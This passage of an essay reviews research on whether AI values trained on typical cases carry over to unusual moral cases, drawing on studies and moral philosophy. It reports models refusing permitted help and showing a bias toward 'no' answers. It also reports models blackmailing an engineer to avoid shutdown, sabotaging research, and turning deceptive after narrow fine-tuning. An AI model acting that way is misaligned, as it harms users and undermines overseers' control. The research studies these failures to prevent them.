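Liu and colleagues published the largest experiment of this kind in October 2026. They took four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from Qwen 3. From each they made 49 models with DPO and 66 by imitation (supervised fine-tuning), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Each of the 460 models learned a single value from Anthropic's constitution. Comparisons between the two methods use only the 49 values that both covered. Before DPO, they trained the base models to follow instructions, using 19,748 examples that a filter had classified as irrelevant to all the values under study.

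The researchers then tested every model on 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. In one scenario, a gardener with no time to check local advice demands a yes or no on whether to prune his roses before a frost. Giving him a confident answer conflicts with admitting uncertainty. A judge model scored how well each response served a value, and each model's alignment score for that value was its average over all scenarios involving the value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

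Let a be the starting model's alignment score on some value, and a′ the score after training on another value. The generalization score is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a,

G = (a′ − a) / a if a′ < a.

If training on honest feedback raises a model's consideration for third parties from 0.6 to 0.8, G is 0.5, because training has closed half of the remaining gap. If it lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.45, G is −0.25. Losses are divided by the starting score, a, so that G doesn't become extremely negative when a is close to 1. If they were divided by the remaining gap, a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 would count as −6 instead of −0.67.

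Training a model on a value moved it towards that value by 0.26 to 0.42 on average, depending on the base model and method. It also had large side effects on other values. With DPO on the smaller Qwen model, the average effect was 0.33 on the trained value and 0.18 on each of the others, in either direction. The worst side effect was −0.79. Some of these effects may come from fine-tuning in general, since the score compares a trained model with its starting point and not with a model trained on random pairs.

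Similarity between written descriptions predicted these side effects poorly, with a correlation of only 0.05. The same embedding model did much better with example answers that followed or violated each value, so the text embeddings were not the main problem. The descriptions fell short because each one names an aim but leaves out most of the habits that serve it. "Caveats that match the real risk" and "no unsolicited moralizing" share no words, yet an answer that follows one will often follow the other.

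The best predictors used the model's internal activations. To build one of them, called a persona vector, the researchers averaged the activations over answers that follow a value and subtracted the average over answers that violate it, which gives a direction in the model's internal space. When the directions for two values were similar, training on one tended to raise the other. The best of these predictors reached a correlation of 0.45, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. No symmetric measure of similarity could have exceeded about 0.89, because training on honesty can affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty.

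Persona vectors also helped predict which combinations of values would hold up under pressure. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on 64 sets of six values, then inserted into the conversation a reply that broke one of the values, as if the model had written it. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors were more likely to return to their values (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions did not reliably predict this (a correlation of 0.12, which chance could explain).

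The patterns of side effects correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 across different base models trained with the same method, but at only 0.58 to 0.69 between DPO and imitation, even when the base model was the same. At first sight, then, the training method matters more than the base model.

But the two methods also used different data. The DPO pairs came from public preference datasets, while a Qwen model wrote the answers used for imitation, and only DPO had the neutral first stage. The method, the data or the extra stage could each explain the difference. This also wasn't human feedback in the usual sense, because a model picked which answer in each pair served the value better. All four base models were pretrained on broadly similar text, so the agreement between their results doesn't show that pretraining is unimportant. The results may agree because similar pretraining organizes values in similar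 ways.

The experiment measures whether training on one value spreads to other values, so it doesn't show whether training on typical cases carries over to atypical ones. For a model that learns to refuse plain lies, the inspection in May is a less familiar case of the same value, honesty. The data might contain an answer, because each model also faced new scenarios about the value it had learned. Someone could sort those scenarios by typicality and see whether the improvement shrinks in the less typical ones.

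A smaller study supports the same conclusion about how the effects of training spread. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to match the spread of opinion in American surveys. The more closely people's answers on two topics were related, the more training on one topic improved the match on the other. However, training a copy of the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud* damaged its creative writing, an effect that would have been hard to predict from the data.

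### Chat training and the preference for doing nothing

The best evidence that feedback training is to blame concerns omission bias, a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. People have this bias, as the peanut salad experiment showed. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that it was stronger in language models, which usually endorsed inaction in moral dilemmas. The paper's second study, which compared the models with 474 people, repeated the finding, as did its third, which used 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

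Most of the models also tended to answer "no", a bias that people lacked. Their advice could therefore flip when the question changed from whether to do something to whether to refrain from it. Researchers need both wordings to separate this bias from omission bias. Suppose a model answers "no" to "Should I act?" 90% of the time and to "Should I refrain?" 40% of the time. It favours inaction in 90% of its answers to the first question and 60% of its answers to the second. The average, 75%, is a fairer measure of its omission bias than the 90% from the first question alone.

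In the fourth study, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version, and Centaur, which was trained on people's choices in psychological experiments. Including Centaur makes this a better design than a plain before-and-after comparison, because Centaur should also have the biases if fine-tuning of any kind produced them, whereas only the chat version should have them if chat training did. According to the abstract of another version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, the biases "likely arise from fine-tuning models for chatbot applications". Elsewhere Cheung and colleagues claim only "some evidence" for this, which seems more accurate for a comparison within one model family.

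The result also doesn't show that human feedback is the cause. Meta trained the chat version of Llama 3.1 with both imitation and preference data, and either could have taught it to say "no". 404 Media quotes the paper's warning that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI". Raters could plausibly pass on a human bias this way, but that explains the bias towards "no" less well, because people don't have it. A habit of refusing requests might explain it better.

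Many of these dilemmas have no agreed answer, so a model that favours inaction more than people do is not necessarily wrong, but advice that reverses when only the wording changes is a mistake on any view. Omission bias matters for atypical cases because harm by omission is one way a wrong can depart from the moral dyad. Still, advising someone not to act in a dilemma is different from excusing a seller who keeps quiet about failing brakes, and the study didn't test whether chat training makes models more lenient towards that kind of silence.

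### Are assistants more coherent than base models?

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) report in *Incoherent Values?* that assistants have more orderly preferences than base models, the opposite of what we would expect if feedback training had made models' values worse. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered from worst to best. A ladder about a recession, for example, would run from the deepest to the mildest. They asked models to choose between each rung and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. If a model prefers a mild recession to a deep one, it should choose the mild one at least as often against the same unrelated statement.

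Each pairing of a ladder with an alternative gives a curve of seven win rates, so each model has 3,000 curves. A model's score is the share of its curves that never fall, so higher is better. (The paper's formula and examples make this clear, although Lazar's essay describes the score as the share of curves with a violation.) The only base model in the study, GLM-4.5 Base, scored 10.1%. The post-trained GLM-4.5 scored 79.5% without reasoning and 70.7% with it. The top score was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

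This is evidence against the charge, but the gap of almost 70 points probably exaggerates the benefit of post-training. The researchers read the base model's choices from the probabilities it gave to each option, but read the other models' choices from their written answers. An assistant that always gives the same answer when the options are in the same order can only have a win rate of 0, 0.5 or 1, and ties count as passes. If the base model's win rates were more finely graded, tiny dips would make it fail. About one in 61 random sequences of seven values on the three-point scale never decreases, compared with one in 5,040 when there are no ties.

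Other measures suggest that the base model's preferences were far from random. Its curves lay very close to a steady trend (an average fit of 0.96 out of 1), and 87% of them tested positive for a rising trend. According to an appendix, the trend was strong but ran in the wrong direction, which seems to conflict with that test. Whichever direction is correct, the base model was responding to the rungs, so "incoherent" is a poor description of its behavior.

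The score can overrate assistants too. A flat curve passes, so a model that ignored the rungs entirely would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves, and with reasoning on, only 58% showed a reliable upward trend. Some flat curves are sensible, since even a deep recession may be better than a terrible alternative, but the score alone doesn't distinguish these from curves that are flat because the model ignored the rungs.

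Misunderstanding the ladders doesn't explain the failures, since almost all the models put the rungs in the right order when they compared them directly, with an average accuracy of about 97%. Answering without reasoning does explain part of the incoherence. Reasoning raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score from 25.3% to 58.2% and the full-sized model's from 41.3% to 58.6%, even though their training was unchanged.

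Lazar reports that models were more coherent on statements close to their alignment training. He suggests that post-training selects one character from the many that a base model can imitate, and that far from the training data the model reverts to a mix of them. This would confirm the worry, but he calls it a hypothesis that his team has yet to test. The paper attributes the same differences to disagreement in the text that models learn from. Without reasoning, models averaged 68% on life and species but only 40% on religion and 38% on personal freedom, subjects on which people write contradictory things.

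Both explanations rest on very few items. The final set has four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion. Nobody measured how close any statement was to the post-training data, and outsiders could not do so for most of these models because the developers keep the data private. Repeating the test at each training stage of an open model such as Olmo would be a much better way to choose between the two explanations.

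### Feedback against imitation

Feedback training may also look better when it is compared with more imitation training rather than with no post-training. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Robert Kirk and colleagues compared feedback training with imitation training on summarizing text and following instructions. Models trained with feedback did better on new kinds of input, and their advantage tended to grow as the inputs became less like the training data, but their answers were less varied.

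There is good reason to expect this, because a model trained by imitation learns from finished answers that someone else wrote and gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, including bad ones. But the advantage depends on the scores being right, which they would not be if the reward model had learned only to mark down false statements. The tasks that Kirk and colleagues chose did not have this problem, and their models are now old and small. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against the general claim that feedback training generalizes badly than for its reliability in atypical moral cases.

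### Training that spreads too far

The effects of narrow training can spread much too far, whereas the worry so far has been that values learned from typical cases won't spread far enough. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they became hostile and deceptive in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

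Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, produced emergent misalignment in three sizes of GPT-4.1. They trained some copies on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then gave the models 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or harmful advice, and scored how harmful the responses were from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.07 for the original models, 0.71 after training on the trivia answers and 0.39 after training on the insecure code. These scores show the models near their worst, because the researchers kept only the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt.

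Retraining on correct answers undid some of the damage. The average fell from 0.71 to 0.43 for the trivia models and from 0.39 to 0.24 for the code models, though the full-sized trivia model recovered much more, from 0.80 to 0.18. The models' statements about themselves recovered faster than their behaviour. After retraining, the trivia models expressed harmful intentions at a rate of only 0.09, so relying on their answers alone would have given too optimistic a picture.

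Emergent misalignment is hard to reconcile with premise 3, the claim that a learner extends its judgments by resemblance, because a wrong answer about geography does not resemble an insult. The model seems to have learned something broader that would explain the wrong answers, such as that it is the kind of assistant that misleads people. Good behaviour might spread in the same way, from refusing plain lies to refusing the advertisement about the inspection. Liu and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which training on specific positive traits improved behaviour across a range of tests. They also cite an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less accurate, so training for a virtue can also have broad side effects.

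None of this is specifically a fault of human feedback. Vaugrante and colleagues used only imitation, as did the original experiment with insecure code. These results and the worry about typical cases both involve underspecification, because the training examples fit a narrow lesson as well as a broad one.

Models can also confuse one kind of value with another without deliberate narrow training. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked models to rate the grammar of sentences about good and bad deeds. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water. Its ratings of grammar and morality correlated at 0.46, compared with 0.05 for people. Reversing the direction in the model's activations that represents moral value made its grammar ratings more accurate.

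The cause of this confusion is not settled. Cho and colleagues suggest that training practices may be responsible, because the confusion did not depend on a model's size and was similar among models from the same family. But models in a family share both pretraining and post-training, and only a comparison with the base models could separate the effects of the two.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. As developers, the team sees more of Claude's training than outsiders do, but its judgment comes from experience rather than a controlled comparison. *Teaching Claude Why*, also from Anthropic, found that some training carries over to very different situations.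 The team's judgment also covers alignment training as a whole, which at Anthropic includes written principles, model-written examples and reinforcement learning as well as human preferences. It therefore supports the worry that trained values can stay narrow, but it doesn't show that human feedback is the cause.

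## What counts as the right answer in an unusual case?

Whether a verdict is a failure depends on the standard used to judge it. A lie about new brakes is wrong by nearly any standard, but in unusual cases, different standards can lead to different answers.

Suppose an engineer at a carmaker asks a model which of two airbags to fit. In a serious crash, a driver with airbag A has a 2% chance of dying. With airbag B she has a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself will kill her. Over 100,000 serious crashes, 2,000 drivers would die with A and 1,010 with B, including ten killed by the airbag meant to protect them. In 2003, Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff reported that when they gave people a choice like this, most preferred the airbag with the higher overall risk of death.

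### Four standards and two airbags

If the right answer is what most people say, the model should probably recommend A, assuming that people want the engineer to choose as they would for themselves. Many experiments on models use this standard because researchers can find out what most people say with a survey. But a majority can be wrong. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) describes how critics raised this objection to Delphi, an early system trained on people's moral judgments. They pointed out that an average judgment often just reflects the majority or the status quo.

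Another standard is what people would say after reflection. Koehler and Gershoff found that most people chose the safer option when an ordinary risk of the same size replaced the risk of being killed by the safety device. Someone who sees both results may decide that she gave ten deaths too much weight because of how they happened, and switch to B. Or she may decide that being killed by one's own airbag really is worse.

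It is also unclear how much reflection this standard requires. The philosopher Richard Brandt asked what people would prefer after full exposure to logic and the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* objects that there seems to be no way to find out what someone would want if she were indefinitely informed. An hour of discussion is easier to arrange, but its outcome may depend on who leads it.

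A moral theory gives a clearer answer if we know which theory is correct. Under utilitarianism, the right choice is whatever is best overall for everyone affected, which is B because it saves 990 lives. A could be right under a theory that treats causing a death as much worse than failing to prevent one. Philosophers disagree about which theory is correct, and one of the main ways they test a theory is by checking what it implies about unusual cases. If we then use the theory that does best on these tests to decide unusual cases, we are partly relying on the judgments we wanted to check.

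Finally, we can ask whether a verdict fits the judge's other verdicts. A model that recommends a vaccine with a rare fatal side effect will have trouble defending airbag A, since the vaccine also occasionally kills someone it was meant to protect. The model has to find a relevant difference or change one of its answers. Coherence doesn't show which answer to change, because a model that opposed both the vaccine and airbag B would also be coherent, even though following its advice would lead to many deaths.

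Lazar's laboratory tests whether a model's responses are well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range, and whether its judgments are coherent with one another. It doesn't assume that dilemmas have objectively right answers, so a well-argued case for either airbag might pass. Lazar takes his idea of coherence from John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit. Lazar's tests let researchers evaluate models without first settling debates in moral philosophy, but they can't detect a mistake that a whole society finds acceptable.

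Sometimes neither option is better. In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu asked four models in April 2025 to act as a chief executive who can afford to make factories safer or to cut their pollution, but not both. People tend to split about evenly on such dilemmas and find them harder than routine choices, like one between a better-paid job and a shorter commute. The models chose more decisively than people and, on average, rated both kinds of choice about equally hard.

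Hubbard and colleagues suggest that the two options, safety and cutting pollution, may be "on a par", the philosopher Ruth Chang's term for options that are not exactly equal even though neither is better. If so, a model that always picks safety has not chosen wrongly, because a group can split evenly even if each person in it would always choose the same way. But the model would be wrong to claim that cutting pollution was clearly worse.

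### Should we trust intuition about unusual cases?

If most people prefer airbag A, either they have noticed something that the number of deaths leaves out, or their intuition is wrong. The philosopher R. M. Hare gave a general reason to distrust intuition in unusual cases. In *Moral Conflicts* (1978), he describes intuitions as fairly simple reaction patterns that people acquire from past situations and apply to new ones with similar important features. We can't do without them, because nobody can learn principles beyond a certain complexity, and a principle that covers many situations has to ignore most of their details. Hare compares a person without such patterns to a driver who has to work out from scratch, at every moment, how to use the steering wheel and brake.

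But every new situation differs from past ones in some way, and intuition can't settle whether the difference matters, because the question is whether the intuition still applies. Hare imagines smuggling a young woman out of East Berlin in his luggage because the police would put pressure on her to inform on her father. A guard asks what is in the trunk. Hare is certain he ought to lie, but he would feel guilty about it. He regards the guilt as a sign of a good upbringing, not as evidence that he should tell the truth.

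For such cases, Hare recommends what he calls critical thinking. You describe the situation without naming anyone, then look for a judgment you could accept for every situation exactly like it, whoever you were in it. Hare argued that this means giving equal weight to everyone's preferences, and so reaching the same verdicts as utilitarians. With the airbags, you would have to imagine being each driver. That favours B, unless drivers' dread of being killed by an airbag outweighs 990 extra deaths. It is unclear from Hare's writings whether such a preference should count if it rests on a misunderstanding of the risks.

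Hare did not want people to think critically all the time, because they are often in a hurry and are good at convincing themselves that a convenient lie does no harm. A rule that allowed adultery when a marriage was ending anyway might do more good than a flat prohibition if everyone applied it honestly, but too many people would decide that it covered them. He therefore wanted people to have firm intuitions in ordinary life and to feel bad about violating them.

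In *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, McDonough (1992) objects that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposes, so people would need critical thinking very often. Bernard Williams doubted that one person could combine rule-based and critical thinking. Suppose a sheriff could prevent a mass lynching by executing one suspect. Hare can say that critical thinking itself recommends training people never to consider this. But Williams argued that the sheriff's horror is a way of seeing the situation, and that he can't keep seeing it that way while regarding his horror as a device for satisfying preferences.

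In 2005, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar case without relying on Hare's theory. He argued that people use moral heuristics, simple rules that usually work well, but apply them too widely. One is to punish betrayals of trust. This makes sense for a corrupt guard but not for an airbag, which can't betray anyone. Another is to condemn anyone who knowingly causes a death. In experiments by Kip Viscusi, mock jurors punished carmakers more harshly for weighing the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. A company that never considered the risk could therefore be punished less than one that did.

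Joshua Greene, whose experiments supplied some of the evidence for rules in moral judgment, compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and work well in the situations they were designed for. In a 2014 article, he argued that our automatic moral responses become reliable only through trial and error, whether in evolution, a culture or one person's life, so it would be a "cognitive miracle" if they were reliable on problems with which we have no such experience. In one of his studies, 31% of people approved of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway tram and save five others, but 63% approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. Few people would say on reflection that pushing him by hand makes that much moral difference.

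Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the argument depends entirely on this last step. We can't dismiss the reaction to pushing unless we already judge that pushing is no worse than using the switch, and that judgment is itself an intuition about an unusual case. Peter Railton defended intuitions more directly, arguing that they often come from a flexible learning system that models a situation and what may follow, so they can respond sensibly to new combinations of familiar facts. Frances Kamm's work relies on elaborate invented cases, which can isolate one factor as a laboratory experiment does. In ordinary life, for example, we can rarely separate the effect on our judgment of harming someone as a means from the effect of disliking the person who does it.

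A speaker in the Gifford Lectures on religion and philosophy pointed out that people are often much better at seeing which considerations matter in a hard case than at stating the principles behind them. He would generally trust an experienced doctor on medical ethics over most moral philosophers. This is a good defence of trained intuition, but Greene could accept it because the doctor has had years of trial and error.

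How far we should trust our verdict on an unusual case depends largely on whether the case is unfamiliar or only atypical. The truthful advertisement about the inspection in May is atypical because it contains no false statement, but nearly everyone has had practice with half-truths, so Greene's argument gives little reason to distrust our verdict on it. His argument gives more reason to distrust our verdict on a risk spread over a million drivers, because nobody ever sees such a risk as a whole. Adding unfamiliar cases like this one to preference data would not help much if raters judged them in a few seconds, because the model would learn the raters' automatic responses where those are least reliable.

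### Is there a pattern to learn?

Hare's critical thinking ends in a principle, even if a very detailed one. Moral particularists doubt that morality consists of principles at all. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one situation can count against it in another. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, gives the example of returning a borrowed item, which is usually good but wrong if the lender turns out to have stolen it. Similarly, truth normally counts in an advertisement's favour, but in the advertisement about the inspection, the true sentence deceives the buyer.

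Dancy's opponents, called generalists, reply that a principle can include such reversals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Kant arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when it is consistent with the moral law. Morality may therefore have principles even if reversals occur, but reversals make it harder to learn from examples. A learner that gives each feature a fixed weight, like the simple prototype model of dishonesty, can't represent them. A neural network can, but if truth counts in favour of the answer in every training example, the data contain no evidence of when it stops doing so.

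John McDowell raised a deeper problem in 1981. He argued that if a list of dishonest acts were described only in non-moral terms, such as who said what and what happened next, the descriptions might reveal nothing that unites those acts and excludes all others. Someone who didn't understand dishonesty might then be unable to continue the list, however long it was. McDowell accepted that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way, but he argued that this doesn't guarantee a non-moral pattern shared by all dishonest acts. Philosophers call this idea the "shapelessness" of moral categories.

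Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, distinguishes two versions of the shapelessness claim. The weaker one is that no non-moral pattern is part of a moral word's meaning, so knowing what "dishonest" means wouldn't be enough to reveal one. The stronger one is that no such pattern exists, so even someone who knew of every dishonest act couldn't find one. He finds no direct argument for the stronger claim in the literature. He also argues that shapelessness, if real, isn't special to morality, since many other words would have it too. For example, cases of pain may have nothing in common except that they are all pain.

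Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They point out that our verdicts depend heavily on non-moral information. We may condemn a broken promise, approve of it when we learn that it saved a life, and condemn it again when we learn that many more people died as a result. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) sets out their argument from learning. People have finite minds and learn a moral word from finitely many examples, yet they can apply it to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that the best explanation is that the examples share a pattern that people have picked up. The pattern may be very complicated, and perhaps nobody can state it.

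A learner needs some pattern in the right verdicts to judge situations it hasn't seen. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, which gives 1,048,576 possible kinds. If the right verdict on each kind were unrelated to the verdicts on the others, a learner who had seen 10,000 kinds would know the answer for less than 1% of all kinds and could only guess the rest. If each fact instead had a fixed weight in the verdict, a few hundred varied examples would usually be enough to get most of the rest right.

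Particularists don't think that moral verdicts are random, though, and Tsu collects several other explanations of how people could learn moral words:

- Learners may pick up the properties of typical examples, as Rosch's work suggests, without finding anything that all members share. Tsu credits this reply to Dancy, who defended particularism in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999).
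- They may learn defaults along with what overrides them. We assume that a bird can fly until we hear that it is a penguin.
- They may need to share a community's interests and sense of what matters. In Tsu's example, an old man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees filial piety, while an outsider could watch him do it several times and still not understand.

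The appeal to typical examples may rescue particularism, but it amounts to premise 3, that a learner extends its judgments by resemblance, and it gives anyone training a model no reason to expect good results when resemblance misleads. Defaults are more promising, but the learner must see some exceptions or have another way to work them out. The appeal to shared interests is the most encouraging for language models, because it supports the reply from pretraining. If "misleading" has no simple description in terms of wording, a system that starts only with wording will have difficulty learning it from labels, but a model pretrained on a wide range of text may already have the concept.

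Tsu also cites Jay Garfield's objection that any shared pattern would have to be simple enough for people to learn, yet hardly anyone has tried to state one. Neural networks weaken this objection, because they learn to recognize cats from labelled pictures although nobody can write out the pattern they use. A trained network is also a finite formula that turns text into a score, so its use of "dishonest" must follow some non-moral pattern, even if that pattern takes billions of numbers to write down. This doesn't show that the correct use of the word follows the same pattern, or any pattern.

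The dispute also affects how much we should expect of a good moral judge. Some generalists argue that nobody could judge reliably across the full range of new situations unless a limited number of considerations worked in regular ways. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Leibowitz, is that moral wisdom is a broad skill that can still fail in utterly new circumstances. If that is right, even a wise person would make mistakes in some unusual cases, and a few such mistakes by a model would not show that it had learned the wrong values.

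### Extending our concepts in our own way

In an unusual case, there may be no correct answer for even a perfect learner to find. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, compares philosophy with distribution shift. Our intuitions and habits show how a concept applies in a limited range of cases, as training data do for a model. In philosophy, we decide what the concept covers in other cases, and sometimes revise our earlier judgments too.

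Carlsmith thinks that in many cases, such as whether we may use pigs in medical experiments, no extension of our values may be objectively correct. People with different values will disagree, but even people who start with the same values could reach different verdicts if they refined them differently. We may still want AI systems to refine values our way because it is ours, although we can't describe how we do it very well. Teaching them to do this may be less like teaching mathematics than like bringing someone up in a culture. Armstrong similarly thinks that human value has no true essence to discover.

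This is close to the standard of reflection, except that we no longer have to discover anything by reflecting. If our way of thinking leads to airbag B, that alone would make it the right choice. Carlsmith accepts that people may not share one way of thinking. He compares this problem to the question of whom an AI system should be aligned with, which he leaves open. His view also makes it harder to say that a whole society has extended its concepts badly, unless its own methods would eventually lead it to change its mind.

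He does not think that AI systems need to match our reasoning exactly. It takes no subtle philosophy to see that killing everyone or lying about one's motives is unacceptable, and a well-behaved system that is unsure can often ask. He also thinks that less may be at stake when it is unclear whether a concept applies. For example, it is unclear whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but such a pattern may also lack most of what we value in living things.

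That last point holds better for borderline cases than for atypical ones. The advertisement about the inspection lacks a typical feature of dishonesty, but it puts the buyer in as much danger as a lie would. Carlsmith worries most about manipulation. Very capable systems will have ways of influencing people that we don't understand, so they will have to extend our idea of manipulation to cases we can't judge ourselves. Asking us may not help, because a system could influence our answer too. He expects such systems to be able to work out how people would extend the idea, and is more concerned about whether they will act on that understanding.

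### Which failures depend on the standard?

Some mistakes researchers have found in models are mistakes by any of these standards. GPT-4o-mini strongly condemned running on a marathon course to win. Most people disagreed, and reflection seems unlikely to change their minds. No serious moral theory forbids winning a race fairly, and a model that condemned it could hardly approve of any other sport without contradicting itself.

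We can also recognize some failures without knowing the right answer. A model is inconsistent if an unrelated story about a foul smell changes its choice, or if rewording a question reverses its advice. If one option is better, for whatever reason, at least one of the model's conflicting answers is wrong.

The refusals to help people get around unjust rules are harder to classify. The test kept only clear injustices, so a model that judges that the tenant should report the Somali family to her landlord is wrong by the majority standard, and almost certainly by the others. If it judges that she should send the false "all clear" reports but won't help her, its judgment is correct and only its policy of refusing is in question.

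Other results, such as GPT-4's strong preference for pedestrians or the low weight models give to family ties, are failures if a model should match the average person, but perhaps not if it should follow a correct moral theory. Whether the models' strong omission bias is a failure also depends on which theory is correct. A utilitarian would say people already have too much of this bias and the models have even more of it. Someone who thinks doing harm is much worse than allowing it could say the models are closer to the truth than people are.

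## Which training methods carry over better to unusual cases?

The proposals for making a model's values hold up away from its training data attack different steps of the original worry.

| Method | Step it attacks | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching the reasons behind values | Premise 3, that a learner extends its judgments by resemblance | Large gains on tests unlike the training data |
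| Adding and choosing data | Premise 2, that the data crowd around typical cases | Good for varied training in general, thin for atypical cases |
| Looking up decided cases | Premise 4, that resemblance sometimes misleads | Mostly proposals |
| Giving models human-like similarity judgments | Premise 4 | Small experiments |
| Asking what everyone affected could accept | Premise 3 | Hardly any |
| Noticing unfamiliar cases and asking | The conclusion, since a person can step in before the values fail | No general working system |

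### Teaching the reasons

In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing this, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so their pretraining data could not have included them.

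Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, while the dilemmas had the model use tools such as email. With little relevant safety training, the model seems to have fallen back on portrayals of AIs in its pretraining data, many of them from science fiction. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude.

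The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas. The table shows how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training, averaged over tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the word fragments that models read.

| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
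| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its ethics (about 30 million) | 3% |
| More of the same (85 million) | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own (3 million) | 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

In the advice data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the assistant, which has no tools and nothing at stake, helps them think it through. Training on this data still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the test, and the resulting model also did best on a separate automated audit. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

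Most of the difference came from the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. This is good evidence that the quality of the answers matters, not just the choice of dilemmas. But it doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because a rewrite can change the advice as well as the explanation.

Another method was to train the base model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

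These results are better evidence about whether models act on their values than about whether they recognize atypical wrongs. Blackmail is a typical wrong, with a scheming agent and a frightened victim, and the test differed from the training data in its setting. The advice data also deliberately included many difficult cases, so the experiment can't show that good reasons make up for a lack of such cases. A more direct test would train a model only on reasoned advice about plain lies, then use it as a sales agent and check whether it leaves out the mechanic's warning.

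Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, more directly addressed the underlying problem that the same examples can fit more than one lesson. They first trained one copy of a Llama model on documents that explained certain tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, by a liking for affordable things. They trained another copy on documents that explained the same tastes by a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on identical chats expressing those tastes. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. An explanation can therefore affect which lesson a model learns from the examples. In principle, the documents could explain that plain lies are wrong because they mislead people, a reason that also applies to the advertisement about the inspection in May.

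Li and colleagues then trained two Qwen models on documents about self-preservation, followed by example conversations. Misbehaviour in dilemmas like Anthropic's fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on example conversations with written-out reasoning, without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14%. With far more examples, the second model did about as well without the documents.

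OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found less carryover. It trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, and another copy on documents about AIs that choose badly. The two copies differed on questions close to the documents, but they scored much alike on realistic chat and agent tests, and on one benchmark the copy that had read about bad AIs behaved better. The documents explained the AIs' choices, so giving reasons was not enough to make the training carry over. One likely explanation is that OpenAI deliberately left out safety training afterwards. Li and colleagues found that documents and examples together worked far better than either alone.

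Developers could also begin teaching values earlier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) did so from the start of pretraining. Two models trained this way matched a constitution's ranking of values 75% and 65% of the time, compared with 28–32% for models trained by other methods. Another model, Claude Fable 5, inferred this ranking from the constitution, so these figures depend partly on its interpretation.

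### Rules or judgment?

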